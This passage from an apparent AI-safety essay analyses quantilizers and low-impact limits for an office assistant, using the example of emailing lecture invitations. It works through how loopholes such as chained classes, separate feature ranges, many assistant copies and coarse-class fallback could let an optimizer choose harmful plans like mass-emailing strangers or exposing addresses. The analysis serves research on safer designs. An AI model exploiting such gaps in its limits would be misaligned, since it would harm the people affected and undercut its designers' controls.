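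Fixed bands prevent these chains. If harm is proportional to the number of emails, $k$ can't exceed the ratio between the top and bottom of a band. Covering 1 to 10,000 emails takes five bands if each starts at ten times the previous one, and $k$ is then below 10. With doubling bands, it takes 14, and $k$ is below 2. But fixed bands have sharp edges, as with arrival times rounded to the hour. In the tenfold bands, the assistant may send 99 emails if people send only 10, but not if they send 100.

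A designer could avoid both chains and edges by giving up classes and letting each human action pass its probability to nearby machine actions. Let $K(m\mid h)$ be the share that human action $h$ gives to machine action $m$, with the shares for each $h$ adding up to 1. Then

$$p_M(m)=\sum_h p(h)\,K(m\mid h).$$

This never counts a human action twice, because each one divides its probability only once. If every human action has a machine neighbour, and the machine actions near $h$ average at most $\delta$ more harm than $h$, then

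$$\sum_m Q(m)\,c(m)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_h p(h)\sum_m K(m\mid h)\,c(m)\;\le\;\frac{C+\delta}{q}.$$

With a tolerance of 10%, a person's 40 emails would support a machine sending 36 to 44. They would not support 45 or 10,000, because probability moves only once and so can't reach those numbers through a series of small steps. The designer still has to decide which outcomes count as near, since adding one email usually makes little difference, while adding one fact to a polite refusal can leak confidential information.

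### Loose matching within human ranges

Taylor and colleagues describe a related aim, which they call a conservative concept. If a system has seen 10,000 screwdrivers, its concept of a screwdriver shouldn't be so simple that it includes extremely tiny ones, or so narrow that it includes only those 10,000, which would prevent the system from ever making another. They say it isn't clear what makes such a concept reasonable, or whether reasonable concepts form a natural category.

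For office work, a designer might match actions loosely by purpose but require a few features to stay within the range of what humans do. The most useful features to limit are probably how long the job takes, how many messages are sent, who receives them and what they disclose. The assistant could then use any wording or software to invite people to the lecture, but it couldn't write to 10,000 strangers. It could also meet a minimum duration just by waiting.

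The result depends on where the ranges end. If they include everything people have done, visible addresses are allowed, because 5% of human invitations have them. Splitting the probability evenly among the three permitted plans gives visible addresses a base probability of one third. They score highest, so a 0.1-quantilizer always shows them and does 40 units of harm. If the ranges exclude the most revealing 5% of human jobs, the quantilizer always writes separately and does 4 units of harm. Excluding those jobs leaves a reachable share of 0.95, which raises the general limit by only about 5%.

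The designer must discard everything outside the ranges rather than put it in a class of its own. Otherwise that class would contain both the visible addresses and the 10,000 strangers, with a human probability of 0.05. An even split between the two would give the strangers 0.025, which a 0.1-quantilizer could raise to 0.25.

Separate ranges can also allow combinations that no person would produce. Suppose people took five minutes to email ten colleagues and an hour to email the 40 guests. Separate ranges for the number of emails and the time taken would then allow 40 emails in five minutes, or eight a minute, though nobody sent more than two a minute. The designer can add a limit on speed, but other harmful combinations may be harder to predict, such as disclosing an ordinary amount of information to an ordinary recipient who shouldn't have it.

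The ranges also need to cover all copies of the assistant together. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that several low-impact AIs could have a large combined effect, and suggest making each one indifferent to the others. They call this a patch for one problem, and observe that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the idea is safe.

Guo and colleagues object that designing limits and penalties by hand takes a lot of work, and hope that learned movements will keep programs to a human pace without them. But a human pace can be too slow for the task. In their hammering test, people needed 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the program was allowed only 200. The ordinary program always succeeded within that limit, while the human-like one succeeded 56% of the time, or 72% when it had 450 steps. An assistant working at a human pace might similarly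 miss a deadline. The designer then has to decide whether meeting the deadline justifies actions faster than any that people have shown to be safe.

### Falling back to a coarser class

A designer may hope to use a fine record where it contains human examples and a coarser one where it doesn't. This resembles Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with good statistics. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a statistical reason for a similar approach. Finer groupings describe a problem more accurately, but coarser ones have more data in each group, so the paper's algorithm uses hypothesis tests to balance the error from coarse grouping against the error from limited data.

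For a quantilizer, however, unrestricted fallback removes the protection of the fine record. The fine record rules out a machine action exactly when no human action shares its class, which is also when the fallback applies. If the designer keeps moving to coarser records until a match appears, the permitted actions are the same as under the coarsest record, although their probabilities may differ. The looser limit then applies to new kinds of plan, which the designer knows least about, while routine invitations keep the tighter one.

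In the lecture example, writing to the strangers has no human counterpart under the fine record, but it has thousands under the coarser description "invites people to the lecture". Suppose the designer gives it 1% of the base probability, and a better list makes it the highest-scoring plan. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose it 10% of the time. This alone would add 100 units to the expected harm, nearly twice the original limit of 52. A statistical test might not prevent this, because it can compare only recorded data, and nobody has recorded the hidden harms.

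The same difficulty arises when there is data on two coarser classes but none on their overlap. Suppose the office knows how often donors complain about invitations and how often people complain about Sunday emails, but has no record of a Sunday email to a donor. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues, against Reichenbach, that one can often still draw a reasonable conclusion. That may be enough to estimate complaints, but the quantilizer also needs to know how often people send such emails. If 10% of invitations go to donors and 5% go out on Sundays, treating the two as independent gives the combination a probability of 0.5%. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise this to 50%. But the true figure may be zero because staff avoid emailing donors on Sundays.

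A more cautious fallback would drop only details that the designer has good reason to think harmless and keep the limits on duration, number, recipients and disclosure at every level. An invitation in a new font could then get its probability from earlier invitations. The message to 10,000 strangers would still have no human match, and the assistant would have to ask a person before sending it.
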